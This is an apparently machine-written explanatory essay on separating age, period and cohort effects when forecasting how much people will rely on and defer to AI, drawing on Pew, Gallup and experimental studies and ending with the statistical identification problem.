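# Separating cohort effects from period effects in forecasts of human reliance on AI

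## Three explanations of why young people use AI more

In February 2026, 61 percent of US adults under 30 used ChatGPT, compared with 19 percent of those aged 65 and over. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people. They also report that ChatGPT use has risen in every age group since 2023.

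Anyone who forecasts how much people will rely on AI in twenty or forty years needs a view on why young people use it more now. They may use chatbots more because of their stage of life (an age effect), because of the years in which they grew up (a cohort effect), or because conditions in the mid-2020s have reached them first (a period effect). Epidemiologists and social scientists have known this distinction for about 150 years, as Bell notes in *Age period cohort analysis* (2020), but they still often misunderstand it.

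### The three effects

An age effect is a difference caused by people's age or stage of life. Young people may use AI more because many of them are at school or university and, unlike most 40-year-olds, have essays to write. Researchers have observed age effects in voting for longer. In a 2015 guide to its work on generations, Pew Research Center noted that young Americans vote less than their elders, that the Baby Boomers (born 1946 to 1964) did the same in their youth, and that Boomers are now among the most likely to vote.

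If AI use follows this pattern, today's 20-year-olds will at 40 use AI about as much as 40-year-olds do now. The 20-year-olds of 2046 will use it about as much as today's do, and use across the whole population will stay level except for some drift as the mix of ages changes. The predicted fall by age 40 is small, though. Gottfried and colleagues found that 55 percent of people aged 30 to 49 used ChatGPT, only six points below the share of under-30s. Most of the drop comes later in life, and today's 20-year-olds do not turn 65 until 2071, so forecasters may still not know in twenty years whether this group's use falls with age.

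A cohort effect is a difference tied to when people were born that persists as they age. INED, the French institute for demographic research, defines a birth cohort as everyone born in a particular year, though researchers often group people by a span of years, such as Millennials. In Bell's example, a population's diet can improve even though no individual's does, because newer cohorts form healthier habits early on. Someone who learned at 15 to begin every piece of writing with a chatbot may still do so at 40.

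If the difference is a cohort effect, today's 20-year-olds will keep their present level of use as they age. The population's average would rise slowly through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people enter adulthood, even if no individual's use changed. The over-65s of 2046 are already 45 or older, so they would still use AI much less than the young. Use among the 20-year-olds of 2046 is harder to forecast, because a cohort effect among people born around 2006 implies nothing about people born in 2026. The forecaster has to add an assumption, usually that children will go on growing up with AI and take to it at least as readily as the 2006 cohort did.

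A period effect is a change caused by conditions in a given year that affects people of all ages. Those conditions could include better models, lower prices or a chatbot built into every phone. If period effects alone explain AI use, a forecast doesn't need to account for birth year or stage of life. Conditions in 2046 would determine how much 20-year-olds, 40-year-olds and everyone else use AI that year, and the population's use would change as fast as the conditions do.

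A period effect in the strict sense, a change that affects all ages equally, can account for the rise in AI use since 2023 but not for the gap between young and old. Current conditions can produce a gap only if they reach some ages sooner. There is some evidence that they do, since 66 percent of adults under 30 told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI chatbots, compared with 20 percent of those 65 and over. If older people catch up, the gap will close even if young people don't use AI less as they age. If the early start instead has a lasting effect on those who were young at the time, it has become a cohort effect. According to Columbia Public Health's *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*, epidemiologists define a cohort effect as a period effect that people experience differently depending on their age.

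Several effects can operate at once. American support for same-sex marriage rose from 36 percent in 2005 to 55 percent in 2015. Younger generations entered adulthood more supportive and stayed so, which points to cohort replacement, but support also rose within every generation, which points to a period effect. AI use shows a similar pattern so far, since young people use it more and use has risen at all ages. Age, period and cohort effects are not causes in themselves. Bell remarks that the Second World War raised mortality, rather than anything intrinsic to the years 1939 to 1945. A forecast of AI use likewise needs to identify specific causes, such as having essays to write, phones, or early habits.

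### How long each effect lasts

Cohort effects do not always last, and period effects do not always pass. People often assume otherwise when they ask whether young people's greater use of AI is a lasting generational change or a passing novelty.

The spread of piped water was a lasting period effect. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables*, nearly half of American homes in 1940 lacked complete plumbing, meaning hot and cold piped water, a bathtub or shower, and a flush toilet. The share fell to about a third in 1950, a sixth in 1960 and 1 percent in 1990. These figures don't show residents' ages, but plumbing serves everyone in a home, young and old, and few households have given it up. One event can have both lasting and temporary period effects. Pew Research Center observed that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Americans went on giving priority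 to fighting terrorism, while the surge of patriotism and unity soon gave way to argument over the Iraq war.

Cohort effects can shrink and return. In 1973, 43 percent of adult Boomers favoured legalising marijuana, compared with 16 percent of the Silent Generation (born 1928 to 1945), a gap of 27 points. By 1990 the gap had shrunk to 3 points, with support at 17 and 14 percent. By 2015 it was back up to 21 points, with support at 50 and 29 percent. A forecast based on the 1973 gap would have been badly wrong in 1990 but fairly accurate in 2015. Middle age does not explain the dip, since only 21 percent of Generation X favoured legalisation in 1990, when its oldest members were in their early to mid-twenties. Pew points to the Reagan and Bush administrations' hard line on drugs, a period effect that nearly erased the cohort difference for a time.

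Other cohort effects last a lifetime. *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* (Smith, 2020) describes research by Firebaugh and Chen on American women after the Nineteenth Amendment gave them the vote in 1920. The longer women had lived without the vote, the less likely they were to use it for the rest of their lives, compared with men of the same generation. This difference was still visible in elections between 1952 and 1988, but not among women who had been too young in 1920 to notice their exclusion or who were born later, so even a lifelong cohort effect disappears from the population as the people who have it die.

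The standard statistical model assumes that cohort effects stay constant through life. Luo and Hodges (2019), in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, object that they may also accumulate or diminish. The table below shows the resulting possibilities, taking each effect on its own. The period rows assume that today's age gap exists because new conditions reached young people first, and that it will disappear once those conditions have reached everyone.

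| Explanation | Today's 20-year-olds at 40 | The 20-year-olds of 2046 | The whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age effect | Use AI about as much as today's 40-year-olds | Use AI about as much as today's 20-year-olds | Roughly level |
| Lasting period effect | Share a new, higher level with everyone else | Share the same higher level | Rises as conditions change, then stays up |
| Temporary period effect | Fall back along with everyone else | Start at the lower level | Rises, then falls |
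| Lasting cohort effect | Keep their present level, or exceed it if the effect grows | At least as high, if children still grow up with AI | Rises slowly, over decades |
| Fading cohort effect | Lose much of what set them apart from older cohorts | High at 20, if children still grow up with AI | Rises a little, then levels off |

"Lasting generational change" is the lasting cohort effect. "Passing novelty" is closest to the temporary period effect, but strictly a novelty effect is the extra use that comes from a product being new to a person, and it fades as that person gains experience, whenever they started. It resembles a period effect in national figures because so many people first tried a chatbot within the same few years. The familiar choice between these two explanations omits the rest of the table, including the lasting period effect, under which today's 70-year-olds would also come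 to use AI heavily. The rows can also overlap. If every new cohort starts with high use that fades at the same rate, the outcome is identical to an age effect.

### Mannheim, Ryder and the study of cohorts

The idea that people's birth year has a lasting effect on them owes much to the sociologist Karl Mannheim. In *The Problem of Generations* (1928), he imagined a society in which one generation lived forever and none followed it. He reasoned that its members would have to learn how to forget, because in real societies newcomers do the forgetting. Newcomers meet the existing culture in what he called "fresh contact", without a lifetime of experience to fit each new thing into. He argued that these early impressions then shape the meaning of later experience, and that people begin to question things independently at around 17. A 60-year-old who tries a chatbot already has settled ways of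 finding things out, while a 15-year-old may have few.

Mannheim gives less support to a simple cohort forecast than this suggests. He denied that a shared birth year makes a generation. In his view, young people in Prussia and China around 1800 had no common location in history. He also would not group peasants in remote districts with the urban youth of their own country, because the upheavals of the time hardly touched the peasants. By that standard, the 39 percent of American under-30s who do not use ChatGPT may not belong to an "AI generation". Mannheim also held that in a fast-changing society older people grow more receptive to the young, and sometimes adapt better than the age groups in between. Such learning would close the gap in AI use that early impressions would otherwise keep open.

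The demographer Norman Ryder turned the idea into a programme of research with *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965; reprint 1985). He wrote that societies outlive their members through a "demographic metabolism" in which new birth cohorts arrive every year, and he listed technological change among the matters in which young adults are prominent. Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, consider his crucial insight to be that this replacement alone can change a society, without any individual changing. Ryder thought people changed most when young and became more settled after early adulthood, so he wanted researchers to follow cohorts through life and compare their courses. He rejected attempts to divide the outcome into separate age, period and cohort shares, which he called "a question without an answer".

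A single survey cannot show whether a difference between younger and older people comes from their age or their birth year. In a survey taken in 2026, every 20-year-old was born around 2006 and every 70-year-old around 1956. In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample the same questions each time. They can then track a birth cohort as a group, since 20-year-olds in 2026 and 30-year-olds in 2036 are samples of the same cohort, and compare different cohorts at the same age. Pew Research Center now compares generations only when it has this kind of data. In a panel, researchers question the same people repeatedly, so they can see who changed. If use within a cohort holds steady at 60 percent, only a panel can show whether the same people keep using AI or some give it up as others take it up.

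Pew recruits its respondents from a standing panel, but the percentages that Gottfried and colleagues published compare age groups rather than track individuals, so readers can use them only as a repeated cross-section. Pew also changed its question in 2026. Earlier surveys asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it. Columbia Public Health warns that a change in how researchers collect data can itself look like a period effect. A larger problem is that the ChatGPT figures begin in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* recommends ideally at least 50 years of data, enough for several generations to pass through the same stages of life. Even 50 years of data would leave an arithmetical problem, because a person's age and the calendar year together determine the birth year.

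### Reliance and deference

A forecast also has to specify what people will be doing with AI. Using a chatbot now and then is a weak sign of dependence. Reliance means regularly using AI for tasks or decisions that a person would otherwise handle without it. Deference means accepting an AI system's judgement in place of one's own, with little or no checking.

Suppose two people with colds ask a chatbot whether they can take two medicines together. Both used to ring a pharmacist with such questions but now routinely ask the chatbot, so both rely on it. One checks the answer against the leaflet in the box, while the other takes the tablets without checking, so only the second person defers to the chatbot. Deference can also occur without reliance, as when someone who rarely uses AI accepts the automatic summary at the top of a search page.

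Surveys of use do not measure how much people rely on AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 27 percent of adults under 30 and 11 percent of those 65 and over used chatbots for medical advice, but these figures don't show what they did with the advice. Heavy use also doesn't imply a good opinion of the technology, since 48 percent of under-30s expected AI to affect society for the worse over the next twenty years, a larger share than in any older group.

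Reliance and deference may also have different explanations. A 20-year-old who asks a chatbot about a rental contract and accepts the answer may ask just as often at 40, but by then may have signed enough contracts to notice a mistake. If a whole generation followed this pattern, there would be a cohort effect on reliance and an age effect on deference.

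## Measuring reliance and deference by age

To separate age, period and cohort effects, a forecaster needs an outcome that researchers have measured in the same way, at every adult age, in several years. The results go into a table with a row for each age group and a column for each survey. Reading down a column compares people of different ages in the same survey, while reading across a row compares the people in an age group now with those who were in it before. Birth cohorts run diagonally, because their members move into older age groups as the years pass.

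Pew Research Center's ChatGPT series is a good starting point because it covers all adults and includes four surveys. The percentages below come from Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*.

| Age | July 2023 | February 2024 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33 | 43 | 58 | 61 |
| 30–49 | 21 | 27 | 41 | 55 |
| 50–64 | 13 | 17 | 25 | 37 |
| 65 and over | 4 | 6 | 10 | 19 |
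| All adults | 18 | 23 | 34 | 44 |

### Flaws in the ChatGPT series

The 2026 column measures something slightly different from the others. From 2023 to 2025 Pew asked, "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" In 2026 it listed several chatbots and asked which of them people ever use (Pew Research Center, 2026). Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back should answer yes to the old question and no to the new one. Because the old question still counted people who had stopped using ChatGPT, the figures up to 2025 would not have fallen even if many users had lost interest.

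The change may also have distorted the comparison between age groups. By 2025 a larger share of under-30s than of any older group had tried ChatGPT, so more of them could drop out of the count when the wording changed. Their figure rose by only 3 points that year, compared with 14 points among people aged 30 to 49, and the gap between the two groups fell from 17 points to 6. The older group may really have been catching up, but some of the narrowing could come from young people who had stopped using ChatGPT. Pew's figures for chatbots in general show a similar narrowing, from 14 points in 2024 to 5 in 2026, but Pew changed that question in the same way. A survey that gave each wording to a random half of its sample would show how much the change matters.

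In its earlier surveys, Pew counted people who had not heard of ChatGPT as non-users without asking them. That assumption is reasonable, but the awareness figures behind it fluctuate oddly. In Pew Research Center (2025), the share of adults who had heard nothing about ChatGPT fell from 42 percent in March 2023 to 27 percent in July, rose to 34 percent in February 2024, and fell to 20 percent a year later. Some people may have forgotten the name, but a seven-point rise while ChatGPT was spreading suggests a good deal of noise. Any error from this assumption probably affects estimates for older people most, because they are less likely to have heard of chatbots.

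The age bands also differ in width. The first three span 12, 20 and 15 years, and the fourth has no upper limit. Between the first survey and the fourth, people who had been 27 to 29 moved into the 30–49 band and took their habits with them, while a new group of 18- to 20-year-olds entered the youngest band. This changed about a quarter of the birth years in the youngest band, compared with about a seventh in the next. Cohorts are easiest to follow when the width of the age bands equals the time between surveys, such as five-year bands with a survey every five years, because each cohort then moves up exactly one band between surveys. A forecaster who has the individual responses can regroup them by single year of age. Someone working from published tables usually can't, and can't easily combine results from different organisations either. For example, a 2025 poll covered by Newsday found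 that about 6 in 10 adults under 30 and 2 in 10 of those 60 and over had used AI to come up with ideas, but Pew's oldest group starts at 65.

The first two surveys were only seven months apart, so the 10-point rise among under-30s between them was slightly faster per month than the 15-point rise over the following year. The first survey took place in July, when most schools and universities are on holiday. If students use ChatGPT mainly for coursework, some who would have tried it during term had not yet done so.

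### Points, ratios and odds

Even with perfect data, a forecaster has to decide whether to express the age gap as a difference or a ratio. ChatGPT use among under-30s was 29 percentage points higher than among people aged 65 and over in 2023, and 42 points higher in 2026, so the difference grew. But under-30s were eight times as likely to use ChatGPT in 2023 and only three times as likely in 2026, so the ratio shrank.

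Statisticians often compare odds instead, meaning the share who use something divided by the share who do not. The odds of using ChatGPT were about 12 times higher among the under-30s than among the over-65s in each of the first three surveys, and about 7 times higher in 2026, when the wording changed. The choice between odds and percentage points affects long-run forecasts because a percentage can't exceed 100. As young people's use approaches that limit, the gap in points has to shrink if older people's use keeps rising, whatever happens to anyone's underlying inclination to use AI.

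Survey results also depend on which products the question covers. In January 2025, a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) found that 77 percent of adults under 30 used large language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Claude. The shares in the three older groups were 61, 42 and 28 percent. Pew's figures for ChatGPT alone, a month later, were 58, 41, 25 and 10 percent. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups was almost the same in both surveys, at 49 and 48 points, but the youngest group was less than three times as likely as the oldest to use the products in the Elon survey and nearly six times as likely in Pew's. Differences between the samples may explain part of the discrepancy. A forecaster who joined the two surveys into one series would see an apparent sharp fall in use within a month.

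### How the age pattern depends on the measure

In Pew's 2026 survey, 31 percent of chatbot users used one less often than several times a week, so a count of users includes many people who hardly rely on AI. Stricter measures give different age patterns, as these percentages from Gottfried and colleagues show.

| Measure, February 2026 | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
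| Use any AI chatbot | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Use one every day | 31 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| Use one for work (employed adults) | 41 | 43 | 29 | 18 |
| Use one to get news | 15 | 17 | 13 | 8 |
| Use one for emotional support or advice | 20 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Use Copilot | 17 | 22 | 19 | 10 |
| Use Character.ai | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

People aged 30 to 49 are about as likely as under-30s to use AI daily, and perhaps slightly more likely. The same is true of use at work and for news. Copilot, which Microsoft builds into its office software, is as popular with people in their fifties as with people in their twenties. But under-30s are five times as likely as people aged 50 to 64 to turn to a chatbot for emotional support.

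These patterns would lead to different forecasts. Daily use is almost the same from ages 18 to 49, so someone studying it would look for reasons why it drops after 50, such as the kinds of work older people do. Someone studying emotional support would have to decide whether today's 20-year-olds will still confide in chatbots at 50. A single forecast of "AI use" would answer neither question because it would average the two kinds of use together.

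It also matters whether the percentages cover everyone in an age group or only chatbot users. About 47 percent of chatbot users under 30 use one daily, compared with 56 percent of users aged 30 to 49 and 30 percent of those 65 and over. These percentages are useful for studying habits, but who counts as a user keeps changing. If reluctant 70-year-olds start to use chatbots once a month, the share of older users who use them daily will fall even though nobody has cut back. Percentages of the whole age group are therefore safer for population forecasts.

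None of these figures measures what people would have done without the chatbot, which the definition of reliance requires. Daily use comes closest, because someone who uses a chatbot every day has probably given up some other way of doing things. Use at work is another possible proxy, though employers decide much of it.

### Surveys of young people

Pew's survey covers only adults, but Gallup has surveyed Generation Z, the Americans born between 1997 and 2012, including those still at school. Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers nearly 3,500 people aged 13 to 28, and its *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers more than 1,500 aged 14 to 29.

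The share who used AI at least weekly was 47 percent in 2025 and 51 percent in 2026, which Gallup does not consider a statistically meaningful difference. Feelings about AI changed much more. The share who said AI made them excited fell from 36 to 22 percent, and the share who said it made them hopeful fell from 27 to 18 percent. Anger rose from 22 to 31 percent, while anxiety stayed at around 42 percent. Even among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points to 44 percent. A forecaster who used enthusiasm as a proxy for use would have wrongly predicted a sharp decline in use.

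Gallup's age range moves up by a year with each survey, so it follows one set of birth years rather than one set of ages. One year of aging seems unlikely to explain the 14-point drop in excitement in 2026, so a period effect is the likelier explanation. Without asking 40- and 60-year-olds the same questions, though, researchers cannot tell whether excitement fell at all ages or only among the young.

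Gallup also asked how often people use "artificial intelligence", a phrase that people understand differently. In 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots and science fiction. As more people take the phrase to mean chatbots, answers to the same question can change even if behaviour does not.

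Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, has figures for even younger people. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes its survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Thirty-six percent of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as had 55 percent of 11-year-olds and 73 percent of 13-year-olds. Forty-seven percent of teenagers used AI at least weekly in their free time, compared with 26 percent of those aged 9 to 12.

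Use therefore rises steeply with age in childhood and falls with age in later adulthood, so a forecaster who fits one straight line to age will misdescribe both. Part of the childhood rise is also automatic, because a 13-year-old has had four more years than a 9-year-old to try a chatbot, and anyone who has tried one stays counted as a user. Weekly use is a better measure of habit. The survey found little sign of devotion, since only 11 percent of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot" and 4 percent of the young people chose ChatGPT as the platform they could not live without. That does not rule out reliance, because people can rely on a tool, such as a calculator, without feeling attached to it.

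### A panel of adults

For *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative online panel of 12,224 US residents in two waves spanning a year. Younger adults were more likely to use large language models. Use was also more common among men, graduates, and people with higher incomes, analytical jobs or high scores on openness to experience.

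The gaps between groups did not appear to be shrinking, and many seemed to be widening. This does not necessarily conflict with Pew's finding that 30- to 49-year-olds caught up with the under-30s, since the gap between young and old can grow while the middle-aged catch up with the young. Whether a gap appears to grow also depends on whether it is measured in points, ratios or odds. The groupings matter for comparisons by age because schooling, occupation and computer skills all differ between generations, so part of what looks like an age gap in Pew's table may come from these other differences. Differences in schooling would persist as a cohort aged, since graduates keep their degrees.

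Two survey waves can show who started and who stopped using AI during one year, but not whether people who started tend to continue. Government surveys may eventually supply longer series. The Phoenix Center analysed answers to new questions about AI in the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey and found that use falls strongly with age and rises with education and income.

### Measuring deference directly

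Researchers who study advice have a more direct method than a survey of use. They have someone answer a question, show that person some advice, and allow a second answer. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone forecasts sales of 100, an AI system suggests 140, and the person settles on 130. They moved 30 of the 40 units toward the suggestion, so the weight on the advice is 0.75. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it entirely. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports average weights of 0.41 for forecasts from a personal AI and 0.44 for forecasts from a human expert.

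Even here, the result depends on the method of calculation. The ratio becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first answer, so the averages leave out cases where the two are less than five units apart and cut off values below 0 or above 1. A statistical model of the same kind of rounds gives the personal AI a weight of 0.55 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.70). Anyone comparing 20-year-olds in one experiment with 70-year-olds in another could mistake a difference in calculation for a difference between age groups.

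A high weight also doesn't prove deference, because a careful person who checks good advice will adopt it too. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had participants make 50 predictions with AI advice, and measured separately how often they followed correct advice and how often they kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. People who defer will do badly on the second measure, even if they do well on the first.

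People may also agree with an AI system because they would have made the same choice anyway. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment that addresses this problem. Four hundred employed South Koreans with workplace pensions chose an investment portfolio, saw one of two substantially different AI recommendations, assigned at random, and could then revise their choice. Because of the random assignment, a systematic difference between the groups' final portfolios must come from the advice.

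*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) applied a test of this general kind to two age groups in Japan. The researchers gave 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 two moral dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one, by pulling a switch in one dilemma and by pushing a man off a footbridge in the other. Each participant gave a judgement, read a ChatGPT argument for the opposite view, and judged again. The researchers recorded the arguments in advance so that everyone who took the same position saw the same text.

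Older participants reversed their judgement more often than students did, at 39 versus 23 percent in the switch dilemma and 41 versus 32 percent in the footbridge dilemma. The evidence for an age difference in reversals is weak, since a gap this large could arise by chance about 8 times in 100. Older participants also moved significantly further along the rating scale in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma.

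If the result holds, the group that uses AI least may yield to it most. But 84 percent of the students had used a language model before, compared with 12 percent of the older people, so the comparison mixes age with familiarity. Prior use did not predict reversals once the researchers adjusted for age and other factors, but with so few experienced older people, they had little chance of separating the effects of age and familiarity. No participant read the same argument from a human, so older people may have been more open to a good argument from any source. Moral dilemmas also have no correct answer, so changing one's mind about them is only loosely related to taking medication on a chatbot's advice.

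### Trust at different ages

Far more researchers have asked people whether they trust AI than have tested whether they follow its advice. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) showed 1,485 American adults a simulated language model that answered 20 prepared questions about cooking, travel, careers, illnesses and medicines. Generation Z rated the system as less trustworthy than the other generations did. Both Generation Z and Baby Boomers rated its answers as less accurate than the generations in between did. The oldest Generation Z participants were 26, which suggests that the responses date from around 2023, when far fewer people had used chatbots.

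Cohn and colleagues tried to distinguish cohort from age by testing whether generation or exact age better predicted the ratings. Generation better predicted ratings of accuracy, and exact age better predicted a measure of whether people saw the system as honest, unbiased, knowledgeable and on their side. This test cannot separate cohort from age, because in a single survey a generation is just a band of ages. A better fit for generation shows only that ratings do not rise or fall with age in a straight line.

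Earlier research is mixed on whether younger or older people trust AI and automation more. Younger people placed more trust in voice assistants and in chatbots that store personal data, while older people placed more trust in self-driving cars, automated systems and a simulated clinician. In one comparison, students used generative AI more than their teachers did, and the teachers were more likely to say they would check its output. The type of task seems to matter at least as much as the user's age.

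The age pattern also varies by country. In China, *Health equity and public acceptance of large language models in healthcare* reports lower acceptance among older adults, the reverse of the American pattern in trust. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries about using language models for emotional support. Trust was highest among users aged 25 to 44 and lowest among those 65 and over, while users aged 18 to 24 did not show consistently higher trust. But only people who had already used a chatbot for support rated their trust in it, so the results leave out anyone who distrusted chatbots too much to try one for this purpose.

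*Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics* (Rader, Gertz and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to the same questions from about 3,100 American adults in May 2023 and a similar number in November 2025. The share of 18- to 34-year-olds who had heard a lot about generative AI rose by 24 points, but the share who would be comfortable with primary care led by AI fell by 8.4 points. Comfort hardly changed overall, because people aged 35 to 64 moved in a more favourable direction than the young.

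The confidence interval for that fall runs from 1.5 to 15.4 points, so the fall could be trivial or large. The researchers recruited people who had just finished an unrelated online survey, which is not a random sample of the public, although they used the same method both times. In May 2023, people were imagining a technology that most of them had never used. By late 2025, many were judging one they knew, so the same answer may no longer express the same opinion.

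### Do heavy young users defer more?

Young Americans use AI more than older Americans and, on most of these measures, trust it less. Within Generation Z, though, people who use AI more often tend to have a better opinion of it. Gallup found that 44 percent of daily users in that generation were excited about AI, compared with 4 percent of those who never used it. The age gap in trust therefore doesn't clearly show that young people are warier users who check what they read.

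In 2025 Gallup asked Generation Z adults to choose between human and AI versions of five services at the same price, and no more than 30 percent of daily AI users preferred the AI version of any of them. In 2026, 69 percent of Generation Z workers said they would trust work done without AI more, and 28 percent chose work that someone had done with its help. These answers measure preferences about who provides a service or does a job, but they do not show what young adults do with a chatbot's answer when they face a deadline. In the experiment by Tamura and colleagues, general trust in AI did not predict which participants gave way to its arguments.

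Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) measures something closer to behaviour. It reports that about a quarter of adults had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it elsewhere. Among the 18 percent who used AI several times a day, the share was 58 percent. Yet 34 percent of these heavy users said they always checked AI answers against another source, compared with 15 percent of all adults.

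Much of this apparent contradiction disappears after accounting for how often people use AI. Suppose one person asks a chatbot two questions a week and accepts a fifth of the answers unchecked, while another asks thirty and accepts a twentieth unchecked. The first has a 36 percent chance of accepting at least one unchecked answer that week. The second has a 79 percent chance, despite being only a quarter as likely to accept any given answer unchecked. A question about "the past week" therefore partly measures how much people use AI. The figure for always checking is biased in the opposite direction, because a third of Americans have never used a chatbot and so have nothing to check.

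Both quantities are useful in a forecast. The share of answers a person accepts unchecked better reflects their disposition to defer, which might last through life. The number they accept unchecked matters more for the consequences. The careful heavy user in the example still accepts more answers unchecked, about 1.5 a week compared with 0.4. If young people are both heavier users and more sceptical, they could defer less readily than older people and still act on more mistakes.

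The poll's organisers say the country is split by how heavily people use AI rather than by age, but they give the age breakdown only to journalists who ask for it. It is still unclear whether heavy users in their twenties check AI's answers more or less than heavy users in their fifties.

### AI in search results

Anyone who uses a search engine may now read an AI-written summary without having chosen to use AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 72 percent of under-30s ever read such summaries, compared with 68 percent of people aged 30 to 49, 59 percent of those aged 50 to 64, and 38 percent of those 65 and over. Under-30s are less than twice as likely as those 65 and over to read the summaries, but nearly three times as likely to use a chatbot.

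Exposure to AI answers in search results can spread quickly at all ages, because a search company can switch them on for everyone at once. Counting this exposure as use produces a larger period effect and a smaller age gap, but leaving it out misses the main contact that many older people have with AI. Keeping separate series for exposure and deliberate use is best, since the habits of seeking out a chatbot and reading whatever appears at the top of the page may last for different reasons.

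Self-reports of AI use are also less reliable among older people. Fourteen percent of the over-65s were not sure whether they read AI summaries, twice the share among under-30s. Language models are now built into email, word processors and messaging, and Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close Encounters of the AI Kind* warns that surveys may miss people who use them unknowingly. If older people are more likely to overlook the AI in familiar products, part of the measured age gap comes from differences in recognizing AI.

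People can read a search summary without believing it. To measure deference, a researcher would have to check whether people open the sources listed below it, or plant an error in the summary and see who repeats it.

### How many comparable surveys exist

None of the measures described above, whether of deference or of the trust that might lead to it, has more than two comparable waves. The table includes measures of trust because few researchers have observed behaviour.

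| What researchers measured | Source | Comparable waves | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with AI-led primary care | Rader and colleagues | 2 (2023, 2025) | All adults |
| Trust in work done without AI | Gallup | 2 (2025, 2026) | Generation Z workers only |
| Acting on an unchecked AI answer | Washington AI Network | 1 (2026) | All adults |
| Ratings of a simulated language model | Cohn and colleagues | 1 | 18 to 77 |
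| Reversing a judgement after an AI argument | Tamura and colleagues | 1 | 19 to 28 and 65 to 83 |

Two survey waves are too few for a trend analysis by age, let alone one that separates age, period and cohort effects. They give only one difference, which can't show whether a change is speeding up, levelling off or about to reverse, and one unusual sample can produce that entire difference.

A usable series would repeat the same test of behaviour every year or two with people of all ages, and would include some wrong advice among the right. It would also have to account for improvements in AI systems. If people accept 60 percent of a chatbot's answers in 2026 and 80 percent in 2036, they may have become more deferential, or the answers may have become better. Recorded advice like Tamura and colleagues used would hold quality constant, though after ten years it might look dated enough to arouse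 suspicion. For now, forecasters have several years of data about who uses AI, but they have to state their view of future deference as an assumption.

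## Why survey data alone cannot separate the three effects

Suppose Pew had put the same question to every American adult in every year since 2023, and everyone had answered accurately. A forecaster still could not work out from the answers how much of the age gap in AI use is an age effect and how much is a cohort effect. The obstacle is a piece of arithmetic:

birth year = calendar year − age

Researchers normally isolate the effect of one variable by changing it while holding the others constant. They cannot do this with age, period and cohort, because people who are the same age in the same year also have the same birth year, to within a year. Social scientists call this the identification problem.

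### Three slopes and two sums

The problem is easiest to see if all three effects are straight lines. Let α be the number of percentage points that AI use rises with each year of age, π the number it rises with each calendar year, and γ the number it rises with each later year of birth. (The Greek letters are only labels, so π has nothing to do with circles.) A negative α means that use falls as people get older. Then:

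use = constant + α × age + π × year + γ × birth year

Since birth year equals year minus age, anyone can replace it and collect the terms:

use = constant + α × age + π × year + γ × (year − age)

use = constant + (α − γ) × age + (π + γ) × year

The equation no longer contains birth year, so fitting it to survey results gives one number for age and one for survey year, each of which combines two slopes.

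The mixtures correspond to comparisons in a table of survey results. Today's 30-year-olds were surveyed a year later than last year's and were born a year later, so the change at a fixed age is π + γ. A cohort followed for one year gets a year older while the calendar also advances a year, so it changes by α + π. Within a single survey, someone a year older was also born a year earlier, so the difference is α − γ. This last comparison adds no information because α − γ equals (α + π) − (π + γ), which leaves the forecaster with two equations and three unknowns.

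Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, set out how much freedom this leaves. Take any three slopes that fit the data, pick any number v, add it to α and γ, and subtract it from π. The predicted use of any person then changes by:

v × age − v × year + v × birth year = v × (age + birth year − year) = 0

Every cell of the table stays the same whatever the value of v, so infinitely many sets of slopes fit the data equally well. The data still rule out many others. If each of the three slopes is one dimension of a space, the two known sums confine the answer to a single line, which Fosse and Winship call the solution line.

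### Two readings of the ChatGPT figures

The four surveys in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) give rough estimates of both sums. Between 2023 and 2026, ChatGPT use rose by 28 points among under-30s, 34 among people aged 30 to 49, 24 among those aged 50 to 64, and 15 among those 65 and over. The average rise is about 25 points over three calendar years, so π + γ is about 8.4 points a year.

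The figure of 8.4 points a year is calculated as if the surveys were a year apart. The first two were only seven months apart, and with the actual dates the rise is about 9.8 points a year. The example below still uses 8.4, because the correction would add 1.4 to π in both readings and would not change α or γ.

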